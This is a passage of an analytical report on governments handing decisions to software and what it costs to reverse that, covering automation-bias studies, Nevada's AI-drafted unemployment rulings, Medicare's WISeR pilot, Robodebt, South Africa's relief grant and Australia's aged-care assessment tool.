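Suppose ten of the drafts are wrong and each takes twenty minutes to correct. Each correction reduces the time she has to look for other errors. Correcting all ten would take 200 minutes and leave 2.2 minutes to read each of the 100 files. If she instead spent twenty minutes on each of 21 files, she would have to sign the other 79 unread and could expect to catch only about two of the ten mistakes.

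Whether the reviewer still makes the decision depends on her workload, which none of the statutes compared above sets. A manager could turn careful review into a formality by raising her daily target from 20 files to 100, without changing the software or the law.

### When people follow the machine

Another problem, besides time, is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it. It can lead someone to act on a wrong recommendation, or to overlook a problem because the machine didn't flag it.

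In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested whether errors in ChatGPT's suggestions made doctors' diagnoses less accurate. They gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases with suggestions from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the suggestions for three cases contained planted errors. Those doctors scored about 73 per cent for diagnostic accuracy, against 85 per cent for the rest, although all 44 had taken a course on using AI. The sample is small and the errors were deliberate, so the experiment doesn't show how often such mistakes occur in practice.

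In a larger experiment, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination. They had 1,400 bankers and recruiters in Italy and Germany make lending or hiring decisions with AI advice. Participants followed a discriminatory system as readily as one designed to be fair. They told interviewers that they put their company's interests first. Officials have different duties and might behave differently.

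The evidence on officials is less one-sided. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert. In one experiment, members of the public followed advice more readily when it matched stereotypes about a group, a pattern called selective adherence. The civil servants didn't do this, but they took part soon after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefit claims. The scandal may have made them unusually careful.

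*'Just like I thought'* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) reports an experiment with 124 Dutch police officers, who trusted an AI recommendation more when it agreed with their professional judgement. Explaining the recommendation made no difference to their trust.

Selective use shows that an official has an opinion, but it doesn't guarantee good oversight. If she accepts advice only when it confirms her opinion, she will miss the errors that she and the AI share. The two sets of findings may be compatible if people defer to the AI only when they have no view of their own. If so, it matters a great deal whether the reviewer knows the case before she sees the AI's proposal.

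### Chancellors and emperors

In *The Chancellor Trap*, Niu (2026) argues that AI can leave an official approving decisions rather than making them, even though she keeps all her formal powers. Control moves to whatever selects the evidence and writes the draft. This argument largely overlaps with Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority, but Niu adds an account of how the shift happens, drawn from the history of imperial China.

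His best analogy for AI drafting comes from the Ming dynasty. The Hongwu Emperor abolished the post of prime minister in 1380 to keep power for himself, and then had far more documents than one man could handle. Secretaries began attaching to each document a slip with a proposed reply. The emperor could approve it in red ink or write his own answer. Approving a proposal took a moment, but rejecting it meant working through the matter from the beginning, so the secretaries' proposals generally became the decisions.

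Niu calls the difficulty of checking the software's work the "verification gap". To check a draft ruling properly, an official has to repeat the reading that the software was supposed to save her. The risk of blame also gives her a reason to accept the draft, because she alone answers for a mistake she makes by overruling the system, but can point to the system if she follows it and it is wrong.

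In an earlier episode, from the Tang dynasty, court eunuchs who carried messages to the emperor gained the power to decide which reports he saw first. If a report of famine reached him after he had approved a war, it came too late to affect that decision. Niu compares this to software that retrieves a few documents for a language model to read. The official sees what the search found but has no list of what it left out.

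The historical cases explain the mechanism well, but they are poor evidence of how common it is. Niu chose them because each illustrates one way of losing control. Emperors also had no appeal courts, journalists or opposition parties to tell them what a secretary had got wrong.

Niu also predicts that failures will become less visible, because efficient offices absorb them before anyone outside notices. He finds that between 2016 and 2024, countries with more capable and more digital governments had fewer publicly recorded AI failures, after allowing for the growth of their AI industries. That fits his theory, but it could also mean that capable governments make fewer mistakes. Telling these explanations apart would require an independent measure of failures, such as audits of randomly chosen decisions.

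He thinks the trap can be avoided. He recommends what he calls auditable friction, such as deliberate pauses before approval and a record of which documents the software retrieved. In the office with 100 files, adding friction without lowering the target would only leave less time for reading.

### Nevada's five-minute rulings

Someone in Nevada who loses a claim for unemployment benefits can appeal to a referee, a state employee who hears evidence from all sides and issues a written ruling. The pandemic left the state's employment department with thousands of unresolved appeals. NASCIO's *NV Artificial Intelligence* (2025) attributes the backlog to complex law and too few staff. The department began working with Google in September 2023, and the state approved a contract in August 2024.

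The referee still holds the hearing, but by video. Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025) explains that the AI receives a transcript, compares it with similar cases and with state and federal law, and recommends a decision. The referee then verifies the findings and the law. According to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*, the referee must sign the ruling, and two state workers take part in each case. Because the AI's recommendation comes with a full draft, Niu's Ming secretaries are a close comparison.

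Writing a ruling took three hours on average before the project, The Nevada Independent reported when the department first described its plan. The software takes about five minutes, and the department expects human review to add 10 to 30 minutes. Even the low end is more than the four minutes in the hypothetical office. In seven hours, a referee could review 14 drafts at 30 minutes each, or 42 at 10 minutes each. Ten minutes may be enough to review a dispute about one missed deadline, but probably not a case with five witnesses.

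The time saved also depends on the case. By March 2026, the department estimated that the old process took anywhere from ten minutes to several hours. A ruling that once took three hours might now take 35 minutes, but one that took ten minutes might now take longer. To save time on simple cases too, an office would have to shorten the review.

Google's contract required the system to reach the right result nine times out of ten, as judged by state workers, and the department wanted to do somewhat better. The contract figure gives a rough benchmark for the referees. If the drafts only just met it, attentive referees would reject about 10 per cent of them. If referees rejected only 2 per cent, either the software would be doing much better than required or they would be signing about eight wrong rulings in every hundred. The department has published neither an override rate nor a count of later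 reversals on appeal, so it isn't possible to tell how many wrong rulings referees sign.

Tests on old appeals found two serious faults. The tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law, and it failed to use information from all the documents. Christopher Sewell, the department's director, said both had been fixed. A referee can check a citation quickly, but can notice that a draft leaves out an employer's email only if they know the email exists.

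The referee has an advantage over a Ming emperor because she has heard the witnesses. If the same person runs the hearing and signs the ruling, she has probably formed a view before the draft arrives and would notice if the draft contradicted it. The advantage disappears if the department has someone else check the draft or cuts the hearings short.

How much work it takes to disagree also matters. When the department announced the project, it planned for staff to revise any ruling they disagreed with and for the agency to investigate what had happened, according to TechSpot's *Nevada will use Google's AI to help decide if people should receive*. The investigations could expose recurring faults, but they could also lead busy referees to sign rulings they disagree with because objecting is more trouble.

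In *Wrong answers, faster*, an opinion article in The Nevada Independent, human resources consultant Bryan Driscoll argues against the scheme and describes the tool as already in use. He expects that referees who often reject drafts will be seen as bottlenecks, and that review will become a formality over time. That is plausible, but his evidence comes from other settings, including lawsuits over private insurers' refusals, where doctors reportedly spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each refusal.

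Driscoll overstates the lack of legal protection. The federal requirement of a fair hearing still applies, and the Biden-era guidance whose loss he regrets governed federal agencies, so it wouldn't have covered Nevada's tool. His complaint about secrecy is stronger. Claimants can't opt out, and he found it unclear whether anyone would tell them that AI was drafting the ruling. A claimant who doesn't know this won't know to ask whether the referee checked the draft against her documents. If Niu is right that AI makes failures harder to see, that effect is most likely here, where each error affects one person who has little money and no reason to suspect software.

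### Who refuses treatment under WISeR?

Medicare, the US federal health insurance for people who are over 65 or disabled, has traditionally paid for most procedures without requiring approval in advance. In January 2026, it began a six-year pilot in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model, or WISeR. For 13 services that officials consider prone to fraud or overuse, such as steroid injections in the spine, doctors there must now either seek approval first or have the claim reviewed before Medicare pays it. One company in each state does the reviewing, with the help of AI.

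The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) runs the scheme. Under its rules, software can approve a request by itself, but a clinician with relevant expertise must review every refusal. CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* gives "auto-approvals" as the aim wherever possible. The New South Wales road cameras similarly clear people automatically and send the rest to a person. CMS's default is sensible on paper. A mistaken approval may waste money or lead to an unnecessary procedure, but no patient should lose treatment because of software alone.

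However, the clinician works for the company, not for Medicare. If the company refuses a request and the doctor provides the treatment anyway, Medicare's payment contractor denies the claim, according to *U.S. Department of Health and Human Services, Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services* (2026), a legal decision by GAO, the office that audits the government for Congress. GAO found that the notice launching WISeR "effectively transfers decision-making authority" for certain claims to the companies, as Hanson (2026) reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear*.

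One engineer at a WISeR company disputes this. He told Think Global Health anonymously that CMS employees make the final decisions and that the AI does little more than older text-analysis software. He may be right about his own employer, but his account contradicts CMS's published rules. It would also mean that CMS was doing work it had hired six companies to do.

The companies receive a share of what Medicare saves on requests that don't lead to a paid claim. Suppose the share is 20 per cent, as one consultant suggested to Think Global Health, and a company refuses 100 procedures worth $1,000 each. If five patients win on appeal and the other 95 give up, the company earns 95 × $200, or $19,000. It would earn nothing by approving all 100. Low quality scores cut payments by only 5 to 10 per cent, according to EFF, a digital-rights group that sued for the scheme's records, so a company with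 the worst scores would still keep $17,100. The companies' basic incentive is therefore to refuse, although CMS can expel a company that is often wrong, and companies bear the cost of reviewing every resubmission.

The right to be heard is weaker than it looks, because patients can appeal only a denied claim, and there is no claim until someone has provided the treatment. A patient who goes without treatment because she can't risk the bill therefore has nothing to appeal. Her doctor can resubmit the request as often as he likes and discuss it with a reviewer, but the company that refused it handles both.

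Some refusals have also come with little or no explanation. In a survey published by Senator Cantwell's office, hospitals in Washington state reported that refusals often lacked a clear rationale. According to Hanson, CMS sent letters complaining to Virtix Health, which covers Washington, about reports of blank or incomplete decision letters, and to Zyter in Arizona that no decision letters had gone out at all.

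### How often do the clinicians disagree?

Figures from Texas come closest to showing whether humans still decide. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* reports that about 62 per cent of requests there are approved on first submission, rising to 84 per cent after review by physicians at Cohere Health, which runs the scheme in the state. Out of 1,000 requests, that would be 620 approved at first, 220 approved after review and 160 refused. If all 220 later approvals came from physicians overruling the software, they would have disagreed with it on 58 per cent of the 380 requests not approved at first, far too often to be rubber-stamping its decisions.

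The Texas figures show that many requests succeed at a later stage, but not how often a clinician overrules the AI. They may include requests that doctors sent again with better records. The software may also have failed to approve a request only because a page was missing, which is different from recommending refusal.

The Oklahoma figures are even less clear. Jeremy Friese, who runs the company there, Humata Health, told Think Global Health that 88 per cent of requests are approved immediately and that a physician and a nurse review the rest. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) reports instead that, among cases where the clinical data support approval, 88 per cent are approved immediately. If so, the figure measures how quickly such cases are approved, and the overall approval rate could be much lower.

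EFF's records show large differences between the companies. Two of them refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and Virtix refused more than it approved. Innovaccer, in Ohio, warned CMS before the launch that its software wasn't ready and that the company would approve every request until it was. For as long as it did so, neither a person nor an AI system judged the requests. No public figures show how long clinicians spend on each refusal.

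Two cases give some reason to doubt how well clinicians check refusals. James Webb, a radiologist in Tulsa, told Tahir that he had recorded four times that a patient had no numbness, yet the refusal cited numbness. An Arizona doctor requested a neck injection and received a refusal about the middle of the back. Doctors suspect AI errors, while Friese said he hadn't heard of any hallucinations. Whether or not AI was at fault, if the companies followed the rules, a clinician reviewed each refusal and either made the mistake or missed it, even though the patient's file would have exposed it. Two complaints among thousands of refusals are too few to establish an error rate.

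Unlike a Nevada referee, the reviewing clinician has never met the patient and may see the software's assessment before forming a view. Automation bias seems likely under these conditions. CMS audits the companies for accuracy, but accuracy alone wouldn't show whether the clinician or the software made the decision.

WISeR has changed what care people receive. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) summarises Neprash and Barnett's study of the programme's first six months. Compared with other states, use of spinal steroid injections fell by about 15 per cent and use of other targeted services by about 20 per cent. The data weren't limited to Medicare patients. The study also doesn't separate the effect of the AI from the burden of having to ask permission, so a scheme run entirely by people might have reduced treatment just as much.

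Within months, WISeR's delays and refusals had reached newspapers, Congress and a federal court, which counts against Niu's prediction about hidden failures. Doctors knew their patients' files, lost money when requests were refused and had professional associations to speak for them. Mistaken approvals are more likely to stay hidden, because nobody involved has a reason to report them.

CMS has considered extending WISeR. A planning document from June 2025 lists cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances as possible additions, although the official in charge said a year later that CMS was not considering any changes to the list. In July 2026, the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a repeal of WISeR, and a House committee's proposal to cut off its funding stalled. The Senate vote split along party lines, which suggests that WISeR survived because the majority supported it, not because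 it had become too difficult to remove.

Nevada and WISeR are relevant mainly to the review test. Neither confirms a ratchet, because nobody has published checking times or override rates for two different dates. On the reversal test, Nevada's evidence is mixed. The department went ahead with AI rulings after the backlog that prompted them had subsided, but it dropped a plan to use AI for invoices when the benefits didn't appear.

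## What has it cost to take decisions back from machines?

Public bodies have spent between almost nothing and more than A$2 billion on undoing the work of automated decision systems. The largest sums went mostly to refunds and compensation for people the systems had harmed, and there are few figures for the cost of having people make the decisions again. The best-documented cases involve rule-based or statistical systems, because governments haven't used language models long enough for many reversals to have happened.

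### Six American welfare systems

*Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration*, the study by Maxim Dedyaev of the Higher School of Economics in Moscow that describes an "institutional ratchet", tracks whether each of six state and county systems moves over time towards supporting claimants or controlling them. The two uses differ mainly in who bears the loss when the system wrongly flags someone. The state loses money if the system wrongly identifies a family as needing help with rent, whereas a claimant wrongly flagged as a fraud loses her benefit and may have to prove her innocence.

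Dedyaev graded each system at its launch and again after a documented event such as an audit, a budget cycle or a new law. Michigan's system also got a third set of grades, because courts and legislators had forced it to change. Each set covers six features:

- whether the system does what the agency said it would do
- how well appeals work, from 0 (absent or merely formal) to 3 (effective, with the state paying for errors)
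- how tightly the law ties people's entitlements to the system
- whether a person judges the case before the system's output counts, only afterwards, or not at all
- which results the agency advertises, such as money saved or people helped
- who bears the cost when the system wrongly flags someone

He based the grades on 52 documents. He reports 84 grades from 14 points in time, although his list of cases contains only 13.

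| System | Task | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| **New York** unemployment insurance | Detects fraud | An emergency tool from 2020 became permanent, and appeals became harder |
| **Michigan** unemployment insurance (MiDAS) | Detects fraud | A system meant to help pay benefits became a means of accusing claimants, until courts and legislators intervened |
| **Illinois** Medicaid | Assigns patients to health plans | State law tied patients' entitlements to the system, which spread to about 80 per cent of recipients |
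| **Allegheny County** child welfare | Scores risk to children | Almost nothing in nine years |
| **Washington State** foster care | Scores young people's need for support as they leave care | Two new laws strengthened the support |
| **Los Angeles County** homelessness prevention | Finds people likely to lose their homes | No feature moved towards control |

The first of the four propositions Dedyaev tests is that every system contains both support and control from the start, and that the balance depends on how the government sets it up, not on the type of model. His evidence is fairly good. Allegheny, Washington and Los Angeles all use predictive risk scores, but the three systems treat people very differently. Washington's designers wrote down which kind of error they were willing to accept.

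The second proposition is that systems drift towards control more often than towards support. The systems in New York, Michigan and Illinois drifted towards control. In Illinois, a patient on Medicaid, the health insurance programme for people on low incomes, is treated as accepting the plan the system picked if she doesn't respond, and she can't change it after ninety days. But three systems out of six don't establish a general tendency, especially as Dedyaev chose each case to show a particular part of the mechanism.

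The Allegheny result is also hard to interpret. Dedyaev writes that nine years of audits, journalism and federal scrutiny changed none of the six features. But he also reports that the county later began to advertise results related to support, which is a change in one of those features. If that change counts, a system moved towards support without a court or legislature forcing it to, which the second proposition doesn't allow for.

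The third proposition explains the drift. Agencies can easily count money saved and frauds caught, and use the totals to defend their budgets, but a crisis that never happened is much harder to count. New York's labour department advertises more than $36 billion in "prevented fraud". When state auditors asked for evidence, it couldn't document the figure and refused to give them the data they needed to check it. An agency that keeps people in their homes has no comparable number unless it pays researchers to produce one, as Los Angeles did.

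The fourth proposition, the most relevant to reversal costs, is that a system returns towards support only under strong outside pressure, and that the return costs about ten times as much as the original drift, or more. The evidence comes almost entirely from Michigan, the only one of the six cases with a full reversal.

### Nine years in Michigan

Michigan began using its fraud-detection system, MiDAS, in 2013. It could label a claimant a fraud on slight suspicion, without human involvement, and demand repayment plus a substantial penalty. Within a few years it had falsely accused about 40,000 people.

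A legal settlement and new statutes restricted the system in 2017. In 2022 the state's Supreme Court recognised that people could seek damages for violations of their constitutional rights, and in 2024 a court approved a $20 million settlement. By Dedyaev's account, a single administrative decision started the system, and reversing it took nine years.

This comparison exaggerates the difference between the two sides. Counting only the single decision leaves out the work of buying or building the software and connecting it to the state's records, while the nine years include a long fight over compensation. Dedyaev's own list of cases dates the automated fraud findings to 2013–2015, so the software had probably lost the power to accuse people on its own by 2017 at the latest. The later lawsuits were about what the state owed people it had already accused.

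The $20 million was also compensation, averaging only $500 for each of the 40,000 people. It is little help in estimating what Michigan paid for staff to investigate suspected fraud, the cost that would discourage another state from ending a similar system. The lawsuit over the humanities grants likewise reversed decisions but did not end the use of software.

Even by the shorter count, ending automated accusations took longer than starting them and required a lawsuit. Michigan also did not restore its earlier arrangement. Dedyaev finds that the new law limits how far the software's output can bind a claimant but also gave the state a firmer legal basis for using the system to control claimants. Claimants still bear part of the cost of errors.

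### What kept Los Angeles from drifting

Los Angeles County started its homelessness prevention programme in 2021. A model uses records from several agencies to find people who are likely to lose their homes, so that the county can offer them help. California had spent $24 billion on homelessness between 2018 and 2023 while the number of homeless people kept rising, which might have pushed officials to use the programme to look for people who were misusing the help.

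Dedyaev attributes the stability to four features of the programme. The system cannot punish anyone, so a mistaken flag costs the county money without penalising the person flagged. The model's output doesn't count as a decision, because people exercise their judgement before making one. No law ties anyone's entitlements to the score. Outside researchers evaluate the programme continuously, although they had not yet published the main experimental results.

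Washington State adds a fifth safeguard, a legal duty to support young people leaving foster care. Its legislature strengthened the programme through ordinary legislation in 2018 and again in 2022. These laws reinforced support and didn't have to reverse a drift towards control, so they don't contradict the fourth proposition, but they show that outside intervention can be fairly easy.

The Los Angeles system harms some of the people it misjudges. Suppose the programme has room for 1,000 people and the model picks 200 who would have kept their homes anyway. The county pays for those 200, while another 200 who needed the places go without and may never learn that a model ranked them too low. Dedyaev's measure covers only people whom a system wrongly flags, so it misses this harm.

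### Drift towards control and drift towards machines

A government can make a system harsher without giving more decisions to software. If Michigan had replaced MiDAS with 500 inspectors and told them to stop payments on the slightest suspicion, people would have been making the decisions again, but claimants would have been no better off. Los Angeles, by contrast, could let its model choose every recipient without review, and the programme's purpose would still be to help people.

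Only one of the six features, human oversight, directly measures how officials and software divide the work, and it stayed stable in the established systems. In Michigan, the system's function and the quality of appeals were the only features that changed after the launch. The state had handed judgment to the software at the start rather than gradually.

New York extended its fraud tool to a fund for workers who couldn't claim ordinary unemployment benefits. This is a little evidence that delegation itself grew, but one extension could easily be routine adoption. The study therefore supports a ratchet in how some welfare systems treat claimants, but offers little evidence of one in delegation.

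Dedyaev graded every case in the study himself, and a second coder might have graded some differently. When he argues that a crisis can't explain the drift, he describes both the New York and Michigan systems as products of the pandemic, but Michigan's MiDAS began seven years before it. The study provides a useful list of conditions to check elsewhere, but six cases can't show how often drift happens.

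### South Africa's monthly bank check

South Africa introduced its Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for adults with too little money to support themselves during the pandemic. It now pays R370 (about US$23) a month. Software decides who qualifies by checking applicants' bank accounts and government databases for income. Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), an interview with the legal scholar Mark Gaffley, explains that a temporary loan or money held for a relative could look like income.

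In April 2022 the government made online applications compulsory, lowered the income limit and gave the bank check priority whenever it conflicted with other databases. Applications fell from over 15.8 million in March to just over 8.1 million in April, and approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million, according to the High Court's judgment on the grant, *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (Twala, 2025).

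The software approved about 69 per cent of applications in both months, so approvals fell in proportion to applications, and these figures don't show that it became stricter. The new rules may have discouraged people from applying or excluded those without phone or internet access. Wits University describes the change as a fall from 16 million beneficiaries to 5.6 million, but the larger figure seems to be the number of applications.

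The government quickly reversed part of the tightening. Black Sash, a civil society group, challenged the lower income limit in June 2022. The parties settled, and in August the government raised the limit from R350 to R624. The automated checks continued, so changing the income limit was much easier than changing how the state applied the rules.

The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants challenged the checks in July 2023. In January 2025, Judge Leonard Twala held that the rules authorising the database checks and the bank test were unconstitutional. He also ordered the government to accept applications at its offices and to let people submit new evidence when they appealed. The government had asked for about two years to fix the problems, but Twala gave it four months to produce plans for paying people on time and raising the grant.

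Almost two years later, software still makes the decisions. In March 2025, the court allowed the government to appeal (Damons, 2025, *Treasury and SASSA granted leave to appeal ruling on SRD grant*). The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. It had not ruled by 25 November (Damons, 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*).

At the appeal hearing, the government's lawyer said that about 15 million people were on the system and that replacing the automated process with human work would cause "administrative paralysis". He also argued that the grant needs quick checks because it is temporary relief, awarded month by month (Damons, 2026, *South Africa*).

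He was right about the scale. At twenty minutes per file, checking 15 million people every month would take five million hours, the work of more than 30,000 full-time officials. But checking each person once a year would take only about 2,600 officials, and fewer if software approved the clear cases and officials examined only the refusals.

The government adopted a rule requiring monthly checks of 15 million people, which is practical only with software, and then cited that rule as a reason why staff couldn't take over. No large staff had ever processed this grant by hand, so there was no old procedure to restore. Of these cases, this one comes closest to the mechanism that a delegation ratchet requires, although the government could weaken that mechanism by checking people less often.

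The National Treasury told the court that the challengers' demands could cost between R93 billion and R139 billion a year. That estimate covers a larger grant and a higher income limit, and no public estimate separates the cost of those changes from the cost of replacing the software.

The challengers argued that the existing checks were failing. Roberts (2026), in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*, reports their figures of a 33 per cent error rate in the databases and a 99 per cent rejection rate for appeals. If 300 people appealed and the databases were wrong about 100 of them, only three would win, so at least 97 would lose despite having a good case. The government's lawyer answered that people could appeal to correct outdated information, but the government had conceded in the High Court that its appeal process didn't allow further evidence.

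The delay has also affected the plan for permanent income support, which Damons reports the government can't finish until the court rules. In the meantime, the government has extended the grant, which about eight million people receive, until March 2028.

### Robodebt and the aged-care tool

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015 and expanded the next year, looked for people who had been overpaid benefits. It took a person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months and then claimed benefits while unemployed would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including the ones when they earned nothing. The government then demanded money back unless they could disprove the calculation.

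The government stopped relying on averaged income alone in November 2019, after a legal challenge, and conceded that a debt based on it was unlawful. A class action ended in a settlement worth about A$1.8 billion, most of it in refunds and cancelled debts. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation. As in Michigan, these sums mainly reflect the harm the scheme did, including taking money the state was never owed, rather than the cost of giving work back to officials.

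On 1 November 2025, two years after the public inquiry into Robodebt, Australia removed a safeguard from its system for allocating home care to older people. Assessors could no longer override the results of the Integrated Assessment Tool, which sorts people into funding levels and priority groups. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that the government decided on this change before its 2024–25 budget.

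Officials knew the change might be contentious. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026) include an email marked as highly important, sent two and a half weeks before the change, about talking points "on override".

Brown reports in *Labor backs down on irreversible age care algorithm* that the minister, Sam Rae, insists the tool doesn't use AI to set people's care. *Aged Care Single Assessment System*, a report by Australia's national audit office (ANAO), describes it as a "rules-based algorithm", but the type of software makes no difference to an assessor who thinks the result is wrong.

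Restoring the override ought to be unusually easy because assessors still question older people and enter the answers, and lack only the legal power to change the result. Nobody would have to recruit a new workforce or rebuild an old procedure. The government had awarded A$1.5 billion in five-year contracts for organisations to carry out the assessments.

The government had reasons not to let assessors override results. Minister Rae said in *Radio interview with Minister Rae, ABC Radio National* (Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, 2026) that under the old system some people had waited ten months for an assessment and about A$4 billion had gone unspent. The department also argues that standard results share limited funds more fairly. More than 200,000 people had assessments in 2024–25. If assessors raised one result in ten by A$5,000 a year, the extra care would cost about A$100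 million a year.

Older people soon began to challenge the results. *Aged care assessments from humans not AI*, a statement by the opposition politician David Batt, cites 989 requests for review in five months, compared with 170 in all of 2024–25. That is about fourteen times the earlier monthly rate, but a new care programme started at the same time and might have increased requests anyway.

Aged Care Guide, an Australian information service, reports that reviewers upheld 92 decisions and changed or cancelled 132. Another 215 people withdrew, and 102 requests had no legal standing. Reviewers changed or cancelled 59 per cent of the decisions they ruled on. People who ask for a review are more likely than others to have received a bad result, so this figure isn't the tool's overall error rate.

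In mid-2026 the Senate passed an opposition bill to restore the override, although the governing Labor Party voted against it. *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* (Egan, 2026) reports that Rae promised the government would devise its own solution. The government expects a review route for "exceptional circumstances" to begin in January 2027, fourteen months after the override ended. This is narrower than the power to overrule the tool that some headlines announced.

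EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that the Ombudsman, the federal complaints watchdog, found in October that the department had administered the system unreasonably and had failed to follow two of the Robodebt inquiry's recommendations. One called for clear explanations, a way to seek review and public access to the rules behind automated decisions. The other called for a body to audit such decisions. The Ombudsman also recommended a law that would let officials replace a clinically inappropriate result, but the department only "noted" that recommendation.

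Accounts differ on how well the department tested the tool. Aged Care Guide reports evidence to the Senate that the department never trialled the algorithm before the rollout. The department told the Ombudsman that it had run 22,000 live trials of the questions in 2023. Both accounts can be true, because the trials used earlier versions of the tool, under earlier legislation. The Ombudsman didn't test whether the tool's results were correct, so it is unclear how often an assessor would have good reason to override one.

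*Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil, 2026) reports that in late November 2026 an Australian Senate committee called for immediate changes to the law. The committee blames the aged care tool's scoring for severe delays in care. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home program Senate inquiry* (2026) lists long waits, charges and price rises as well as flaws in the tool, so an override would solve only part of the problem.

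A similar dispute may be developing over disability support. Algorithms also assess people's needs under Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme, according to *algorithms make a decision where no human is accountable* (Weisenberger, 2026). If the scheme's staff can't change those results either, restoring the override in aged care wouldn't let them do so, because each scheme has its own legislation.

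### The reversals that nobody sued over

Amsterdam abandoned its welfare-fraud model, Smart Check, before the model replaced any caseworkers. Smart Check scored welfare applications and flagged those that seemed to need investigation. The city tried hard to make it fair, and adjusted it after early tests showed bias against people without Dutch nationality. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw investigated a live pilot on about 1,600 applications in 2023. They reported that the model wrongly flagged Dutch citizens and women more often than others, and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation.

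The city ended the project later that year. It had spent roughly €500,000 on development, but stopping cost almost nothing because caseworkers were still handling applications as usual. Their decisions may also be biased, so leaving the work to them didn't guarantee fairness. The project showed that a government can build a model, test it properly and drop it without a court order.

Oregon's child welfare agency went further and withdrew a tool it had used since 2018. The tool, inspired by Allegheny County's system, scored hotline calls to help staff decide which families to investigate. In 2022 managers emailed staff that the agency would stop using it at the end of June and switch to a structured set of questions. Critical reporting on the Allegheny tool had appeared a few weeks earlier, so outside pressure may have contributed, but no court or legislature forced the change.

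Oregon is the kind of case that could refute Dedyaev's fourth proposition. He wrote in advance that a reversal by ordinary management, at a cost similar to the original shift's, would count against it. He found none among his six systems, but his method made such cases hard to find because he graded systems only around documented events such as lawsuits, audits and statutes. A manager who quietly raises the threshold for a fraud alert, or tells staff to ignore a score, creates no such event.

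Agencies also have little reason to publicise a reversal, because announcing one invites questions about why they bought the system and whom it harmed. Dedyaev suggests looking for unannounced reversals by requesting administrative data and monitoring changes in regulations. Contract renewals and staff instructions would also help, because they would exist even if nobody had complained.

The table shows how each system began and what it took to change it. The amounts measure different things, so they can't be added together to get a single reversal cost.

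| Case | How it began | What forced the change | Time and money | Who decides now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MiDAS**, Michigan | An administrative decision in 2013 | Lawsuits and new statutes | Two to four years to end automatic accusations; compensation of $20 million took until 2024 | The law limits how far software can bind claimants |
| **Robodebt**, Australia | A government programme in 2015 | Lawsuits | Four years to stop; about A$2.3 billion in refunds, cancelled debts and compensation | Officials, who need more evidence than an averaged income |
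| **Relief grant**, South Africa | Emergency rules in 2020, tightened in 2022 | A High Court ruling, now under appeal | More than three years of litigation so far; no estimate for replacing the software | Software |
| **Aged-care tool**, Australia | A budget decision that took effect in November 2025 | Complaints, the Senate and the Ombudsman | Fourteen months to a planned review route; no published cost | Software, with a limited review route due in January 2027 |
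| **Smart Check**, Amsterdam | A pilot in 2023 | The city's own test results | Months; about €500,000 to develop and almost nothing to stop | Caseworkers |
| **Hotline tool**, Oregon | Introduced by the agency in 2018 | A decision by managers, after critical press coverage of a similar tool | Weeks; no published cost | Hotline staff, using set questions |

Stopping was probably easier for Amsterdam and Oregon because their staff still knew how to do the work, and neither government owed large refunds or had to defend the system in court. Having trained staff doesn't ensure that a government will reverse course, however. Australia's aged-care assessors also know the work, but the government doesn't want to give them control over a limited budget.

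These cases are relevant mainly to the reversal test, and the results are mixed. In Michigan, in South Africa and in the Robodebt scheme, changing course took more time and legal force than starting, while Amsterdam and Oregon stopped by ordinary means. No case shows stopping becoming harder relative to starting as time passed, as a ratchet would require.

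## Are governments losing the staff, skills and suppliers they would need to go back?

Amsterdam and Oregon could drop their systems easily because they still had people who could do the work. The US and British governments both cut staff in 2025 and 2026, so fewer of their offices may be able to do the same. Officials mostly gave reasons other than AI for the cuts, although British ministers also said that AI would make savings possible. Changing suppliers has been easier. When President Trump banned the AI company Anthropic from federal work in February 2026, some agencies replaced its models within days, while the Pentagon took about seven months. In the best-documented cases, the work went to another company's AI rather than to people.

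### Cuts first, software second

The US Food and Drug Administration reviews medicines to decide which can go on sale. MedCity News (2026) reports that DOGE cut 20 per cent of the agency's jobs, and that the agency was bringing in AI tools in the hope of reviewing products faster with fewer people.

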